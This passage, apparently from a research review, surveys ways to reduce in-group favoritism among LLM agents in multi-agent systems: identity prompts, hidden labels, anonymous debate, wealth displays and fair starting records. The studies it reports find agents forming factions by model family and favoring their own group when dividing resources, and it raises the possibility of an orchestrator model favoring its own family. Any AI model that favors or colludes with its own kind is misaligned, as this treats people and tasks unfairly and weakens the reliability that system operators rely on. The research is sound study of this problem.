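Dong and colleagues used in-group favoritism to counter a different bias. By default, GPT-4o agreed more with Democratic statements than with Republican ones, so they told it that it was a Republican. They compared this with general instructions to be fair. The table gives the gap between GPT-4o's average agreement with the two sets of statements, on a scale from −3 to +3.

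| Prompt | Gap | Side favored |
|---|---|---|
| No identity | 3.96 | Democratic |
| "Be mindful of not being biased" | 3.78 | Democratic |
| Both party identities | 3.59 | Democratic |
| "Do not discriminate based on the basis of political stances" | 3.00 | Democratic |
| Republican identity | 1.44 | Republican |

Telling GPT-4o that it was a Republican produced the smallest gap but reversed the direction of its bias. The model went from favoring Democratic statements by 3.96 points to favoring Republican ones by 1.44, a swing of 5.40 points. When told that it was a political independent, GPT-4o still favored Democratic statements.

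Equal agreement with each party's statements may also be the wrong goal, because the statements cover different issues and a model could have good reasons to agree with more of one party's. Dong and colleagues take no position on how much bias is appropriate.

The same method worked better on hostile statements about men and women. GPT-4o rejected the statements about women 1.52 points more strongly than those about men. Telling it to suppose it was a man reduced the difference to 0.28, but about 40% of that reduction came from GPT-4o rejecting the statements about women less strongly. An instruction not to discriminate by gender reduced the difference nearly as much, to 0.43, and doesn't require a false identity.

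That instruction may have worked better for gender than for politics because it was easier to apply. The statements about men and women are openly prejudiced, which makes it clear what the instruction forbids, whereas a statement about taxes doesn't mention anyone to discriminate against. Lei and colleagues' instruction was also easy to apply because it told the model to ignore the peer's similarity and judge factual correctness.

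The Republican identity also reduced the gender difference, to 0.93, although the prompt didn't mention men or women, so a single identity can bring other attitudes with it. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model reason from several perspectives, such as male and female, to avoid favoring one. It reports that this method showed less bias than the other prompting methods it compared on BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, without harming reasoning on questions that include it. But BBQ tests stereotypes about people, so the result doesn't show whether the method would reduce favoritism between agents. Dong and colleagues' remedy can't easily be adapted to that problem, because telling a Blue agent that it belongs to Gold would probably just make it favor Gold.

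### Hiding the labels

The simplest change to a system is to hide group membership from agents. Del Giudice and colleagues found no factions in their 12 experiments without labels, but found them in all 24 with true or shuffled family names. Groups that could see true family names also generated 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens per successful game as groups without labels.

Agents might still recognize their own family by its writing style. Del Giudice and colleagues tested this by measuring how predictable peers' messages were to each model. Messages from the model's own family were slightly more predictable, whatever labels were shown, but this did not produce factions when labels were absent. When labels were visible, the model assigned higher probability to votes by peers with the same displayed label, even if the label was false. Hiding labels can therefore prevent factions without disguising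 how agents write.

These agents started each game as strangers. In a system that runs for months, agents may have logs of earlier work, and hiding labels in new messages is much less effective if they can look up each peer's group in those logs. In Chen's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 still favored its own group by 6.58 points out of ten when its peers' labels were hidden, but by only 0.11 when the peers also had new names.

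Removing the labels from the log would help, but an agent might still work out the groups from who had been generous to whom. Giving agents new names for every decision would prevent this, but it would also erase their reputations. Chen's stronger models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, which was possible only because they could identify both. Some of the information that lets an agent favor its group also lets it reward reliable partners.

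### What agents lose when they can't see the sender

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the effect of hiding who wrote an answer, but did not study group labels. In the debates, several copies of one model answer a question, and each copy then sees its own answer and a peer's before answering again. The standard prompt tells the copy which answer is its own, while the anonymous prompt lists both in random order without saying who wrote them.

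The researchers describe each agent's beliefs as a set of weights on the possible answers. Seeing an answer adds to its weight, and the amount can depend on whether the answer came from the agent or a peer. Conformity is how often an agent adopts the peer's answer when the two disagree, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. The difference is:

conformity − obstinacy = [(prior weight on peer's answer − prior weight on own answer) + (weight added for peer − weight added for self)] ÷ total weight

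Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. If it adds 1 for its own answer and 3 for the peer's, the weights become 4 and 5, and it adopts the peer's answer 56% of the time. If it can't tell the answers apart and adds 2 to each, the weights become 5 and 4, and it adopts the peer's answer 44% of the time. In this second case, the second bracket in the equation is zero, so only the agent's prior beliefs matter.

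In the standard debate, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer to medical exam questions in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. In the anonymous debate, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%. Nearly equal rates are expected there, because identical agents that see the same two anonymous answers can't favor the peer's on average.

Anonymity prevented a much larger share of harmful changes than of useful ones. In the anonymous debate, correct agents switched to a peer's wrong answer 64.3% less often, while wrong agents switched to a peer's correct answer 14.9% less often. Overall accuracy hardly changed in the three models for which Choi and colleagues report it, possibly because copies of the same model don't disagree often enough for this difference to matter much.

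Anonymity should do more harm when some agents are better informed than others. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5-7B agents different personas, including a doctor and a general assistant. When the other agents couldn't see who had written the answers, their conformity to the doctor fell from 52% to 35%, and their conformity to the assistant fell from 64% to 43%. Both rates fell by about a third, so anonymity did not reduce the doctor's influence any more than the assistant's. But both personas answered about 80% of the questions correctly on their own, so the other agents had little reason to trust the doctor more. The samples may also have been tiny, since the reported rates match 12 and 8 out of 23 cases for the doctor and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the assistant.

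A model's name can be useful even if it doesn't indicate expertise. Three agents from one family are likely to make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among agents from three different families. An agent that can't see other agents' names can't take this into account. It also can't tell whether a request came from a supervisor or another worker unless the system provides that information separately.

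### Keeping names with an orchestrator

Del Giudice and colleagues propose that an orchestrator, the part of a system that assigns work and directs messages, keep the model names. It could use them to choose agents for tasks, find faults and hold agents accountable. The agents would see only descriptions of abilities relevant to the task.

This would preserve much of the useful information, but the researchers tested only removing the labels, not replacing them with descriptions. If several agents were described as "good at mathematics", that phrase would also be a shared label, and in the researchers' experiments even colors were enough to produce factions. Soffer and colleagues' results suggest a similar risk, since models conformed more to peers with a safety credential, and more still when they had the credential themselves.

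Describing each agent individually, for example by its accuracy on recent tasks, would be less likely to create groups. A first experiment could test whether teams with accurate descriptions outperform teams with none, and whether shuffling the descriptions removes the advantage. If shuffled descriptions still produced clusters of agents with similar abilities, the agents would be using them as labels.

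If the orchestrator is also a language model and sees every name, it might favor models from its own family by assigning them more work or computing time. An ordinary program with fixed rules would avoid this but would be less flexible.

### Printing wealth beside each name

Favoritism also depends on what other information agents can see. One of Chen's experiments had three groups of four agents. Members of the richest group started with 100–110 points, those in the middle group with 50–60, and those in the poorest with 0–10. The prompt listed each agent's wealth beside its name, and any points an agent received were added to its total.

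GPT-4.1 mini favored its own group by 6.7 points out of ten when wealth was hidden and by 4.0 when it was visible, a reduction of about 40%. Chen concludes that displaying wealth makes agents behave "more like economists and less like tribes", whether or not their wealth is equal. Displaying wealth did not eliminate the bias, since agents in every model still favored their own group when all three groups started with the same amount.

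The wealth figures may have given agents something to consider besides group membership, or made the task look like an economics problem. Agents may also have kept more points for themselves, as rich agents did, which would shrink the gap without making the division fairer. Printing an irrelevant number beside each name, such as a room number, would test whether any extra detail weakens the effect of the label.

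Displaying wealth to reduce group bias also changes how agents respond to need. Over ten rounds, the poorest group gained more than the richest in 11 of 15 models, and this redistribution disappeared when wealth was hidden. Redistribution might be desirable in some systems, but it would be a side effect for a designer who wanted only to reduce group bias.

The result matters more for researchers who use agents to simulate societies. A simulation of inequality that shows agents everyone's wealth may underestimate group favoritism and overestimate giving to the poor. Hiding wealth can also skew the results, because people often have some idea of how rich others are. Researchers should show agents roughly what the people they represent would know, and run the simulation with wealth both shown and hidden to see how much the results change.

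### Starting with a fair record

If agents copy how they have seen groups treat each other, showing them a history of equal treatment should reduce favoritism. Chen's results with scripted histories support this. GPT-5.4's favoritism was 1.18 points after a history of equal splits, compared with 8.23 after one in which each group favored itself. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 0.03 and 5.74.

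But Chen designed these histories to explain favoritism, and using them as a remedy raises further problems. The agents could not see the group labels when they made their decisions, so visible labels might bring back some of the favoritism. The agents also made separate decisions instead of continuing to play. In a live system, one small act of favoritism would enter the log, where other agents could see and copy it, so the fair start might wear off after a few rounds.

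A fabricated record would also mislead agents about who is reliable. A better design would create a real record by having the program enforce equal splits for the first five rounds. Agents could then play another 20 rounds freely, with their labels visible. If favoritism were still near zero in round 25, the enforced rounds would have established a lasting norm. Adding one agent that always favors its own group would test how easily the norm breaks down.

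Equal splits aren't always fair or useful, however. An agent dividing computing time should give more to a job that needs more, and a history of equal splits might teach it to ignore need as well as group membership. The opening rounds for such a system should show agents allocating time by need, regardless of group.

A public reprimand also changes the record, but in Chen's experiments it restored agents' preference for a group that had mistreated them, so it isn't a remedy for favoritism.

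### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it acts on | Where tested | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore identity | Instruction | GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | Newer models, arbitrary labels, dividing resources |
| Argue both sides | Instruction | GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | The same, and whether ordinary reasoning works as well |
| Virtual advisers | Instruction | GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | The same, and whether ordinary reasoning works as well |
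| Adopt the disfavored identity | Instruction | GPT-4o and three other models from 2024 or earlier, survey statements | Behavior toward other agents |
| Reason from several identities | Instruction | Stereotype questions | Favoritism between agents |
| Hide group labels | Label | Open models in team games; 18 models dividing points | Long-running teams doing ordinary work |
| Give peers new names | Names that link peers to the record | 18 models dividing points | The cost of losing reputations |
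| Hide who wrote an answer | Label for self and peer | Debates between open models | Teams with a real expert |
| Show abilities instead of names | Label | Proposal only | Whether shared descriptions create factions |
| Show wealth | Other information about peers | Points divided between three groups | Whether agents divide gifts more evenly or give less |
| Start with a fair record | Record of behavior | 18 models, scripted histories | Whether it lasts in live interaction |

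No study has compared the remedies on the same task, so the size of their effects can't be used to rank them. They could also interfere with one another. New names would make a fair record harder to use, because an agent couldn't connect its peers to anything they had done. An instruction to ignore groups would be easier to combine with the other remedies, since it takes almost no effort to add and leaves the names and the record intact. Chen's societies would be a good place to test this instruction, because some models there give nearly every point to their own side.
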